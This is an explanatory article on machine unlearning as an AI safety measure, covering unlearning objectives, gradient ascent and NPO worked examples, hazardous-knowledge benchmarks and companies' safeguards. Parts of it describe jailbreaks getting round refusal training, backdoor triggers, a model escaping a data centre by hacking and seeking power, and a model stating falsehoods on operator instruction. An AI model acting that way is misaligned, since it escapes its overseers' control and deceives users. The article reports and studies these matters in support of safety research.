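# Unlearning as a Safety Measure for AI Models, and Who Decides What Is Removed

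## What machine unlearning is and how it came to be used for safety

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses, or stops showing, chosen knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. Computer scientists developed it mainly to remove people's personal data from models when they asked. Since about 2023, researchers have also used these methods on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to stop abusive or dangerous answers and to remove knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. People disagree about how far a model can lose such knowledge and who should choose what it loses.

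### Why there is no row to delete

A language model consists of numbers called weights. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, describes a network of nodes arranged in layers, with a weight on each connection between nodes. Training sets these weights. A program gives the network a stretch of text, checks how much probability the network assigned to the word that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. It repeats this step over an enormous body of text. What the finished model has learned about any subject, such as Paris or influenza, is stored in its weights.

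An administrator can delete a fact from a database by removing its row, and the other rows stay as they were. A model has no such rows, because each training example slightly changes a great many weights, and each weight depends on a great many examples. The EDPB describes information as "absorbed" in the weights, from which someone may still be able to extract it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) concludes that nobody can cleanly locate and delete a single piece of information in a model. Facts also depend on one another, and *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) asks whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

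Anyone who wants to remove something from a model has to use examples. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it must keep. If a user asks a company to delete her data, the forget set is her data and the retain set is everyone else's. If the target is knowledge of dangerous viruses, the forget set might be virology papers and the retain set ordinary biology texts.

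### What counts as having unlearned

Exact unlearning means retraining without the forget set, or following a procedure guaranteed to give the same result. Two training runs on identical data end with slightly different weights, depending on the random starting values and the order of the examples, so the formal definition that Yoon and colleagues use compares probabilities. The procedure must produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would.

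A scheme called SISA provides this guarantee with less computation than retraining from scratch. As Liu (2024) explains in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, the developer splits the training data into N parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To delete an item, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained it, which takes roughly 1/N of the computation of full retraining. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), even this takes too much computation for large language models.

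The alternative is approximate unlearning, which adjusts an existing model to resemble one that never saw the forget set, without guaranteeing that it does. Theorists have tried to bound the difference between unlearning and retraining without the forget set. They require that, for any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set is at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus a small amount δ, and that the same holds with the two procedures swapped. If ε and δ are near zero, nobody could reliably tell the two procedures apart. But Liu points out that many of these results apply only to "convex" models, for which training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, and large neural networks are not convex.

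In practice, people try a method and measure how well it works. A public competition in 2023 gave entrants a small image model trained on faces and asked them to produce 512 unlearned copies that would match 512 secretly retrained ones. The retrained models scored about 0.19 on the organisers' metric. The winning entry scored about 0.12, by Liu's account, and the simplest method about 0.06. This was about as easy as unlearning gets, because the network was small and the forget set was precisely listed.

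Removal means that the information is no longer in the weights, while suppression means that it is still there but the model or the system around it does not normally output it. A wrong answer on a test could result from either. In *SoK*, a survey of methods, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) suggest that data protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. Yoon and colleagues accept that withholding an answer is often sufficient when the only concern is what users see, but not when the forgetting has to survive later changes to the model.

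The other distinction is between capability, which is what a model can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do. A model may be able to write racist abuse but almost never do so. Counting abusive replies in ordinary conversations measures propensity, while giving the model a virology exam measures capability. Researchers have used unlearning to reduce both, but success with one is weak evidence of success with the other.

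Several related safeguards are easy to confuse with unlearning. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests without removing its knowledge. An output filter checks text after the model produces it and blocks unwanted content, leaving the weights unchanged. Data filtering removes unwanted material from the training data before training begins. Researchers do not always keep these methods distinct from unlearning. Yoon and colleagues, for example, list papers that train a model to answer "I don't know" and present the result as unlearning.

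### The objective in one line

Most approximate methods for language models share one general form. They change the weights so as to make the following quantity as small as possible:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L stands for "loss", a number the procedure tries to reduce. L_forget falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, while L_retain rises as the model gets worse on the retain set. α sets the weight of L_retain relative to L_forget. Ren and colleagues give the same formula with λ in place of α.

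In the simplest version, L_forget is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. Ordinary training minimises −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct text, so the reversed loss is log p. This falls without limit as p approaches zero, from about −0.7 at p = 0.5 to about −4.6 at p = 0.01 and −9.2 at p = 0.0001. Training on this term alone can therefore keep lowering it long after the model has stopped producing the text. Ren and colleagues report that the model's general abilities can collapse as a result, which is why researchers added the retain term. That term is usually either the ordinary training loss on the retain set or a measure of how far the model's next-word predictions have drifted from those of the original model.

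Raising α, the weight on the retain term, protects more of the model's other knowledge but removes less of the unwanted knowledge. At zero, nothing protects the other knowledge. At a very high value, training leaves the weights nearly unchanged, and the unwanted knowledge survives. A usable value lies in between, but the formula does not determine it. The choice matters mainly when the forget and retain sets have a lot in common, as they do with dual-use knowledge, which serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The two terms then push the same weights in opposite directions. Whoever sets α for a virology forget set is therefore deciding, among other things, how much legitimate biology to give up.

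The formula also leaves out the retrained model, which was the earlier standard for success. A low L_forget means that the model does badly on the forget set, but a model that had never seen those examples might do quite well on them. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) stress this point in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. A retrained model can often work out a deleted example from similar ones that remain, and in that case a faithful copy of it should get the example right too. Driving performance as low as possible therefore goes further than a privacy request requires. Matching the retrained model isn't enough when the aim is to remove a weapons recipe, though, because the model might still work out the recipe from the remaining data.

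### From privacy to hazardous knowledge

The earliest work on machine unlearning was meant for testing classifiers and had nothing to do with safety or requests to delete data. Around 2000, Cauwenberghs and Poggio's *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* showed how to train a support vector machine, a type of classifier much simpler than today's networks, one example at a time, and how to reverse the process exactly. The paper called this reversal decremental "unlearning" and used it to estimate how well the classifier would do on new data. The method removed one example, checked whether the classifier still sorted it correctly, then put it back and went on to the next.

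The demand for machine unlearning came from law. In 2014 the EU's top court ruled that people have a "right to be forgotten", which gave them some control over what a search for their name brings up. By October of that year Google had removed more than 170,000 links, according to Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*. Removing a link is easier than removing data from a trained model, because a search index stores links as separate entries.

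The next year, Cao and Yang gave the field its name in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They rewrote learning algorithms so that the model depended on a small number of sums over the training data. Forgetting an example then only required subtracting its contribution from each sum. Their method updated one detector of malicious code in less than a second, while retraining it took more than a day. They wanted to protect privacy, but also to repair a detector after an attacker had slipped false examples into its training data, so the field had a security motive from the start. To make that repair, the operator had to know which examples were false.

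In April 2016 the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*). Article 17 gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data on grounds such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, with exceptions for free expression, public health and scientific research, among others. The article does not mention trained models. Researchers commonly assumed that it covers them, but Bogen and colleagues describe this as still under debate. The right to erasure nonetheless shaped research on unlearning. cleverhans' *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020), a blog post on the research behind SISA, starts from the question of what an organisation should do with its models when users ask for their data back. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has since said that if a company trained a model on unlawfully processed data, regulators may order it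 to erase part of the dataset or, if that is not possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself.

Unlearning came to be used for safety with the arrival of chatbots. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) applied the method to harmful responses and argued for it on practical grounds. The usual way to improve a model's answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, needs examples of good answers, which people have to write. Unlearning needs only bad ones, which developers can collect from user complaints or from testers who try to provoke the model. With only bad examples to learn from, a model can at most be expected to stop giving harmful answers, not to give helpful ones. In 2024 the WMDP benchmark (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) shifted the target from a model's answers to its knowledge. Its multiple-choice questions stand in for hazardous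 knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and an unlearning method does well if it lowers the model's score.

In the same year, Liu divided the motives for unlearning into "access revocation", where someone wants their data back, and "model correction", where the developer wants to fix something undesirable. Liu thought model correction doesn't need formal guarantees, because no law requires it and people are used to deploying models that seem safe enough. That reasoning is fair for rude language, but harder to accept when a model is considered safe to release because it has supposedly lost its weapons knowledge.

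### Deleting records and removing a category

When the purpose of unlearning changed to safety, it became harder to specify what to remove. A person who invokes Article 17 asks for particular records to be deleted. There may be a legal dispute over whether the company must comply, but once that is settled, the company can list the records and judge the unlearning against a model retrained without them. There is no such list for "harmful behaviour". Yoon and colleagues use the example of help with making bombs, where one must decide whether the model should lose only step-by-step instructions for a weapon or broadly relevant chemistry as well. This is a question of policy that the training data cannot settle, however carefully someone compiles the forget set.

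Triantafillou and colleagues formally distinguish deleting records from removing a behaviour. Let D be the training data, S the forget set, and S_full every example in D of the behaviour in question. The goal is the model that training on D would have produced without S when deleting records, or without S_full when removing a behaviour. But people trying to remove a behaviour usually have only S to work with, so the procedure has to generalise from those examples to a category that nobody has written out. When S is only part of S_full, it does not define that category, and two teams could start from the same forget set but intend to remove different things. The link between the forget set and the training data is even looser with large language models, because researchers often cannot see the training data, and their forget set may contain nothing the model was trained on.

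Methods built for one task can fail badly at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and others on corrupted training data. Algorithms that worked when the forget set held every corrupted example failed "catastrophically" when it held only some of them. Unlearning can also remove more than the examples cover. Triantafillou and colleagues cite another group, which observed that a model made to unlearn the steps for theft may also lose the steps for making a bomb. That extra loss is welcome, but nothing guarantees that unlearning won't also remove things people want to keep.

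Some researchers want to resolve the confusion by narrowing the term, but they disagree about which meaning to keep. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of specified data, while Triantafillou and colleagues would call that "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole behaviour. Common usage still covers both, and under either name someone has to decide what counts as part of the behaviour. *OBLIVIATE* (2025), which proposes an unlearning method for language models, describes erasing the knowledge behind toxic, discriminatory or dangerous content as aligning models with "the values of society". A chemistry teacher and a counter-terrorism officer in the same society would probably disagree about which knowledge of explosives to remove, but a forget set can follow only one of their choices.

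## What developers try to remove, and what they have put into use

Researchers have tried to make models unlearn virology, racist abuse and the contents of the Harry Potter books. Some targets are facts, such as which mutation makes a virus more contagious. Others are skills, such as writing code that exploits a browser flaw, or tendencies, such as agreeing with whatever the user says. A forget set can list facts, but it can only give examples of a skill or a tendency. For the models they have released, several leading AI companies mostly describe safeguards other than unlearning.

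### Hazardous knowledge

When the target is dangerous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, the forget set usually consists of technical writing on the subject, and researchers measure success with the multiple-choice questions in WMDP. These questions mainly test factual knowledge, but someone trying to make a weapon also needs skills, such as planning a long series of laboratory steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes two long virology tasks that require a complete plan for acquiring a pathogen. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on these tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. It also scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, on which human experts averaged 0.22. An unlearning method could lower a model's WMDP score considerably and still leave much of its ability to plan.

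Skills are also harder to separate from what the model should keep. Finding a flaw in a program to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to break in, and both depend on ordinary programming. A retain set full of good code therefore preserves some of the skill that the forget set is meant to remove.

Recent results are mixed even on multiple-choice questions. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, reports that existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses the model to four bits per weight. This compression rounds each weight to one of 16 levels so the model can run on cheaper hardware. If unlearning has moved the weights only slightly, the rounding can cancel the change. People compress models routinely, so the knowledge could come back without anyone trying to recover it. The paper proposes a method called MANSU, which first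 finds the parts of the network responsible for the unwanted answers. It describes MANSU as better than the alternatives on the paper's own metrics but not as a complete solution, and notes that open-ended questions would need further testing.

Other researchers use the same hazardous questions but end up training a tendency to refuse. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) used the Chinese model DeepSeek to write a replacement answer to each biology and cybersecurity question in the forget set. The researchers instructed it to decline the request, give the user a logical explanation and offer a constructive alternative, without mentioning anything in the question. A model that learns to give these answers has learned to refuse politely, so in practice this is close to refusal training. The model's knowledge of biology may have changed as well, but the replacement answers alone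 are no evidence of that.

How thorough unlearning has to be depends on the threat. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* distinguishes three levels. At the lowest, the model stops giving the unwanted answer under ordinary questioning. At the middle level, unlearning also weakens the internal trace of the information. The highest, "true forgetting", is the same standard as exact unlearning. The survey matches these levels to five threats:

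| Threat | How it gets into the model | Minimum level for a meaningful defence |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised personal data | Training text | Weakened internal trace |
| Hazardous knowledge | Training text | True forgetting |
| Copyrighted text | Training text | No output under ordinary questioning |
| Confident false statements | Tangled associations between facts | Weakened internal trace |
| Backdoors, where a secret trigger sets off harmful behaviour | Examples planted by an attacker | True forgetting |

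According to the survey, none of the methods reviewed reliably achieves true forgetting, so unlearning does not adequately address the two threats the survey presents as most serious. The survey also describes unlearning as poorly suited to false statements, because no particular training example causes them.

The standard for hazardous knowledge is strict because the survey assumes attackers may have the model's weights. If people can only send the model messages, blocking the answers is enough to stop casual attempts, though a determined attacker may still find a prompt that works. But the standard may be too lenient, since even a retrained model might work out a weapons recipe from the knowledge it kept.

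### Toxic and harmful answers

With toxic language, developers mostly try to remove the model's tendency to produce it. The model must still retain information about slurs so that it can detect abuse in other people's writing. Developers put examples of abusive text in the forget set to get the model to stop producing anything similar.

IBM's *Teaching large language models to "forget" unwanted content* reports that a team led by the IBM scientist Nathalie Baracaldo reduced the toxicity score of one of Meta's open-weight Llama models from 15.4% to 4.8% without making it less accurate on other tasks. IBM has also developed SPUNGE ("split, unlearn, then merge"), a framework that divides the unwanted data into groups, unlearns each group in a separate copy of the model and merges the copies. IBM reports that this worked for toxicity and for hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge while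 preserving general abilities. The figures come from research, and IBM does not present them as describing a product.

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tried to go further and remove what allows a model to be toxic. Their method, REPO, pairs each prompt with a toxic continuation, which belongs to the forget set, and a harmless one, which belongs to the retain set. A small second network learns to tell from the model's internal state at each token (a word or part of a word) whether the text is toxic or harmless. At the same time, the model learns to make its internal states for the two kinds of text indistinguishable. Because the model predicts the next token from this internal state, matching the states should leave it no more likely to continue abusively after toxic text than after harmless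 text.

The model's training minimises

α · L_retain − (1 − α) · L_dom

where L_retain measures how far the model's predictions on harmless text have drifted from the original model's, and L_dom is the second network's error. The minus sign rewards the model when the second network makes mistakes, so −L_dom does the work of L_forget in the general formula. Here α lies between 0 and 1.

The researchers scored the results with the Perspective API, an automated tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. On prompts from outside the training pairs, REPO reduced the average score of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, from 0.486 to 0.215. Accuracy on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, stayed at about 42%. Most of the reduction in toxicity came from training on the forget set. In a separate comparison on the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, training on the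 harmless continuations alone lowered the score only from 0.51 to 0.45, while REPO lowered it to 0.19.

The researchers then tried to undo the unlearning by training each model on ten examples from the forget set. Gemma's toxicity score rose from 0.215 to 0.257, reversing about 15% of the improvement. On the medium-sized GPT-2, REPO had reduced the score from 0.513 to 0.206, and the same attack raised it to 0.294, reversing about 29% of the improvement. When that model had been treated with Circuit Breakers, an older method, the attack raised its score from 0.332 to 0.678, which made it more toxic than it had been before any unlearning.

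REPO therefore resists this attack better than competing methods, but not completely. These models are also far smaller than current commercial ones. The results depend, too, on what Perspective and the people who chose the pairs classify as toxic. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues acknowledge that the method's impact is "strongly determined by whose preferences are being optimized".

### Images, bias, voices and deception

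In image models, the usual target is the ability to produce a kind of picture. For sexual imagery, a forget set could contain explicit images, or only the words that people use to request them. Developers cannot simply collect examples of child-abuse imagery, because possessing it is a crime in most countries. They can instead remove sexual content as a whole, so that the model has none to combine with its ability to draw children. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 instead of unlearning them afterwards. Unlearning can work on image models, at least for narrower targets. IBM describes work on models that turn one image into another, in which researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and JP Morgan Chase removed unwanted elements without degrading the model's other images. One suggested use is to obscure children's faces in drone surveys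 of property.

Social bias is easier to see by comparing answers than by looking at a single one. There is nothing wrong with a model describing one nurse as "she", but there may be a problem if it does so every time. The forget set therefore needs many stereotyped examples, or pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. The model should still be able to describe the stereotypes so that it can, for example, help a teacher explain them. It also has to keep accurate information about differences between groups, such as which diseases are more common in women.

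For voices, the forget set consists of recordings of someone who does not want to be imitated. Deleting the recordings' influence on the model isn't always enough, because some speech systems can copy a voice they have never encountered from a few seconds of audio. A model retrained without the recordings might imitate the person just as well. Developers must then remove the ability to imitate that speaker, by training the model to fail even when a user supplies a sample of the voice.

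Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception are also tendencies. A forget set could contain conversations in which the model flatters or misleads someone. But the abilities involved have legitimate uses. A model that could not construct a lie would be bad at writing crime fiction and probably at spotting fraud. Success therefore has to mean that the model lies less often when it shouldn't, which is hard to test because situations vary so much. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models, but was more willing than recent Claude models to assert something false when an operator instructed it to and the harm seemed low.

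Tendencies can also survive attempts to remove them, even when the developer has full access to the model. For its weapons tests, Anthropic used a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual harmlessness safeguards, because refusals would make the model look less capable than it is. This version still occasionally refused, or performed poorly, on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

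### What companies report using

The clearest statement about industry practice comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) mainly describes what the Forum's members do. It groups unlearning with data filtering as a way to limit capabilities, but lists it under "exploratory methods". The Forum is cautious because a small amount of further training may restore what the model unlearned, and because the model may infer it again from related knowledge. Developers "currently rely more heavily on post-deployment mitigations", which they find easier to implement and assess. These include classifiers that check requests and answers, and limits on who may use a model. Practice may have changed since the Forum published this in June 2025.

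Anthropic's more recent documents fit that description. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Any knowledge of viruses or hacking in Mythos is therefore also in Fable's weights, so in unlearning terms it has been suppressed in Fable, not removed.

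For cybersecurity, the suppression works in two stages. A small detector called a probe reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations and uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block them. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. Anthropic found that the classifiers triggered consistently across its tests of cyber capability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 still has its stronger hacking skills, so the safeguard fails if someone gets past the classifiers, which Anthropic describes as extremely difficult but not impossible. It also fails if someone steals the weights, and Anthropic lists security against theft among its protections for chemical and biological risks.

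A classifier can judge a request by its context and apply different rules to different users, and the developer can change those rules after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. Dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology stayed off limits. If Anthropic had instead used unlearning and removed too much biology, it would have had to go back to earlier weights or teach the model the subject again.

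Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next generation, with one underlying model and two levels of safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the new system card, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the card's summary of training and those in earlier cards.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach to biology. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model for biology and drug discovery that OpenAI made by further training GPT-5.5, its general model. OpenAI added capability in a sensitive field and gave access only to trusted organisations with strong security. Outside biology, the model has the same safety training as GPT-5.5.

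xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports safety training together with an input filter that refuses almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. In xAI's tests, the model complied with practically none of the harmful requests in ordinary chat, and with 1% to 2% when users tried to get round its training. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks using tools, the violation rate was 30%. All of these figures measure propensity. They give no indication of how much dangerous chemistry the model knows.

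These companies could still have used unlearning without announcing it. Anthropic's account of how it trained Fable 5.1 mentions data filtering and further training towards the values in its "constitution", but it doesn't specify which subjects the filters removed. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch of the previous generation, lists training data and methods among the things Anthropic did not disclose. Because Fable and Mythos share weights, Anthropic can't have removed something from Fable that Mythos still has. Anthropic has also experimented with GRAM, a method that trains dual-use knowledge into separate modules that a developer can delete, but that is a research result.

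Some released models have undergone unlearning, though the clearest example is a demonstration. Microsoft researchers trained Llama 2 7B, one of Meta's models, to forget Harry Potter. According to IBM, the original model described Harry Potter as the main character in J.K. Rowling's novels, while the altered one called him "a British actor, writer, and director". The researchers put the altered model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so that others could test it. Companies have also released retrained versions of DeepSeek's models that answer political questions the originals avoided. These count as unlearning only if the term covers removing a tendency to refuse.

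### Why unlearn a model that is already in use

If a developer discovers a problem after release, the thorough solution is to correct the training data and retrain the model from scratch. IBM estimates that this takes months and costs millions of dollars. Baracaldo's team used unlearning to make its Llama model less toxic in 224 seconds. Collecting the forget set and checking the result would add to that, and a larger model would take longer, but unlearning would still take far less time than retraining. Baracaldo compares unlearning to a software patch, which a developer can apply "whenever we see something goes wrong" while keeping data filtering and other defences in place.

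Unlearning also does not require repeating the original training run. A company that builds a product on someone else's open-weight model usually has neither the training data nor the computers to repeat the training, but it has the weights and can put together its own forget and retain sets. The original developer has a reason to act too, because flaws in an open-weight model spread to the models and applications that other people build on it.

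A developer can also update a classifier quickly, so speed alone does not explain why anyone would choose unlearning instead. Baracaldo herself describes unlearning methods as "still in their infancy" and says they don't yet scale well. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, a classifier will often be the easier choice.

People who download a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, and the developer can't redirect their questions about explosives to an older model. Any protection has to be in the weights themselves. But people who have the weights can also train the model further, and the Frontier Model Forum expects unlearned capabilities to return this way.

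## The case for removing dangerous capabilities after training

Refusal training and filters leave dangerous knowledge in a model's weights. Supporters of unlearning want to remove it so that someone who bypasses every safeguard, or obtains the weights, cannot retrieve it.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) makes this argument for biology and cybersecurity. According to the paper, attackers can get around refusal training with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. If the model has lost the dangerous knowledge, it can't provide it even when jailbroken. The amount of knowledge that safeguards hold back varies between models. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* measures it by removing the safeguards from open-weight models and testing what they can then do.

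Li and colleagues also see an advantage of unlearning over data filtering. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them the weights. A customer could use fine-tuning to put back information that the developer had filtered out. But the company can remove what the customer added by running unlearning after the customer's training and before making the model available.

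A drawback of unlearning is that vaccine researchers and security staff lose the knowledge too. Li and colleagues suggest giving ordinary users the unlearned model and approved specialists the original. The company would then have to verify who its customers are and what they intend. Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos is similar, except that Fable's weights still contain the knowledge.

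### Keeping knowledge from the AI itself

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger extends the argument from human misuse to AI systems that might act against the people running them. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, he proposes that developers train a model and then make variants that lack certain information. A model with no information about biology would struggle to threaten anyone with a bioweapon. If 90% of the software flaws recorded in a model's weights are fictitious, and the model can't distinguish them from the real ones, trying to hack its way out of a data centre would probably get it caught.

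Roger would remove virology and most facts about the model's own situation, such as who runs the company and what is happening in the world around it. He thinks a model would find these very hard to work out from scratch. He would also remove known jailbreaks, known methods of persuasion and published descriptions of how an AI might gain power. A model could probably reinvent some of these given enough time to think, so for these he relies on people monitoring the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Models that work on defences against these threats would keep the relevant knowledge.

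One way to do this would be to train the model on documents full of plausible false facts about the forbidden subject. If the model can't distinguish these from the truth, it is limited almost as much as if it lacked the information. Roger admits that the simplest version failed when he and Aghyad Deeb tried it. He also sees ethical problems. The model might give the false information to ordinary users, and a company that lies to its models may find it harder to make credible promises to them later.

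Roger thinks the same approach could remove skills, because even writing Python depends on knowing its syntax and some common patterns. A reader of his essay replied that models may store skills differently from isolated facts. In a few cases, researchers have found the part of a network that carries out a skill and edited it directly, but they have not managed to do the same with large collections of unrelated facts.

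Roger accepts that unlearning has two limits. If a company wants its model to help students with hacking exercises, the model will also have the knowledge to help criminals. And unlearning can't stop a model from rediscovering what was removed, or from reading it in a document that a user supplies. Because more capable models can rediscover more, he does not expect unlearning to contain a radically superintelligent one. He thinks it is useful while AI systems are already dangerous but still depend heavily on what they have memorised.

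### Learning from bad answers alone

Yao, Xu and Liu's *Large Language Model Unlearning* makes a more modest case about what users see. It argues that unlearning is practical because it needs only examples of bad output. Developers can largely automate the search for these by prompting the model until it produces some.

Yao and colleagues argue that a developer with little money should stop harmful answers first, even if the model produces nonsense in their place. A user who asks hundreds of questions and gets one appalling answer may stop trusting the model, even if the other answers were good. Unlearning is also more direct than training from human feedback. If someone asks how to hurt people and the model's most likely next words are the names of weapons, training from human feedback has to raise the probability of good answers over many rounds until they overtake the harmful ones, while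 unlearning directly lowers the probability of the harmful words.

### Gradient ascent

The simplest way to push them down is gradient ascent, which is ordinary training run in reverse. The procedure gives the model a prompt from the forget set together with the unwanted answer, and computes the loss ℓ = −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that answer. It then works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that raises the loss:

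θ_new = θ + λ · ∇ℓ

Here θ is the set of all the model's weights, and λ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The gradient, ∇ℓ, gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient term instead of adding it. The procedure repeats this step for many examples.

An invented model with only three weights is enough to show the side effects. The forget set contains a question about how a certain virus could spread more easily, and the retain set contains one about making a vaccine against the same virus. Weight a represents general knowledge of the virus, b knowledge of how it spreads and c knowledge of vaccines. The probabilities of a correct answer are

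p_forget = σ(a + b)  and  p_retain = σ(a + c)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. All three weights start at 1, so both probabilities are σ(2), or 0.88.

For this model, gradient ascent subtracts λ · (1 − p_forget) from both a and b and does not touch c. With λ = 5, the first update subtracts about 0.60 from each. The probability of the forget answer drops to σ(0.81) = 0.69. But the vaccine answer also depends on a, so its probability drops to σ(1.40) = 0.80, even though the unlearning was not meant to affect it.

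The second update is larger because 1 − p_forget has grown from 0.12 to 0.31. It lowers the probability of the forget answer to 0.09 and that of the vaccine answer to 0.47. The third lowers them to about 0.00001 and 0.009. By then the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer, but each further update still subtracts almost 5 from a.

A retain term would counteract this by pushing a and c back up. Raising c is especially useful because it restores the vaccine answer without restoring the forget answer. If both answers depended on exactly the same weights, the retain term could not restore one without the other.

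Yao and colleagues saw comparable damage in OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Meta. After about 200 batches of gradient ascent, the loss on the harmful examples had risen above 60, but the model still gave harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches, it answered harmful questions with blank space or gibberish. Its answers to harmless questions were similar. When asked which language everyone in Europe speaks, it repeated the word "Answer". Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, explain that lowering the probability of particular words also disrupts the model's predictions of the words that follow, so its sentences become incoherent.

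To limit the damage, Yao and colleagues minimise a sum of three terms:

L = ε₁ · L_fgt + ε₂ · L_rdn + ε₃ · L_nor

L_fgt is the reversed loss on the harmful answers. L_rdn is the ordinary training loss on irrelevant but grammatical answers to the same harmful prompts, which trains the model to produce those answers instead of harmful ones. L_nor measures how far the model's predictions on harmless text have moved from those of the original model, so it serves as the retain term. The three ε's are weights that the developer chooses. The harmless text should have the same format as the harmful examples. If the harmful examples are questions and the harmless text is book chapters, the model may learn to respond badly to questions in general.

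They then compared this method with training from human feedback, using harmful questions and answers from the public PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. An automated moderation model judged the answers to 200 harmful prompts that were not in the unlearning data. Variety in the table is the share of distinct tokens in the model's answers, so a low figure means the answers are repetitive.

| Version of OPT-1.3B | Harmful answers | Variety |
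|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 0.80 |
| Full training from human feedback | 7.5% | 0.88 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 3% | 0.10 |
| The same, with irrelevant answers added | 7% | 0.82 |
| The same, with a fixed refusal in place of irrelevant answers | 3% | 0.82 |

In a 2023 experiment, unlearning took about 2% of the computing time of full training from human feedback, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The comparison favors unlearning somewhat, because the researchers left most settings for the human-feedback training at their defaults. The version with the retain term alone achieved its low rate of harmful answers largely by giving blank or repetitive responses. The version with irrelevant answers produced varied text and was about as safe as the model trained from human feedback, although it was trained on no good answers to the harmful prompts.

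### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, attribute the collapse to the fact that gradient ascent keeps pushing after the model has forgotten. Their method, NPO, is a variant of direct preference optimisation, a common way to train a model on pairs of answers where people have marked one as better. NPO drops the better answer and keeps the worse one. It minimises

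L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (p / p_ref)^β)

over the forget set. As before, p is the probability that the model currently gives the unwanted answer. p_ref is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses.

As p approaches zero, the expression inside the logarithm approaches 1, so the loss approaches zero and can go no lower. The loss in gradient ascent has no such floor. The effect on training is easiest to see from the size of the updates. Each NPO update equals the gradient-ascent update multiplied by

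W = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

At the start, p equals p_ref, so W is 1 and NPO makes the same update as gradient ascent. With β = 1, W falls to about 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. A larger β makes the updates shrink sooner, while a β close to zero makes NPO nearly the same as gradient ascent.

The three-weight model shows the difference, with β = 1, the same learning rate and no retain term:

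| Updates | Forget answer, gradient ascent | Vaccine answer, gradient ascent | Forget answer, NPO | Vaccine answer, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.26 |
| 4 | below 0.000001 | 0.00006 | 0.011 | 0.22 |

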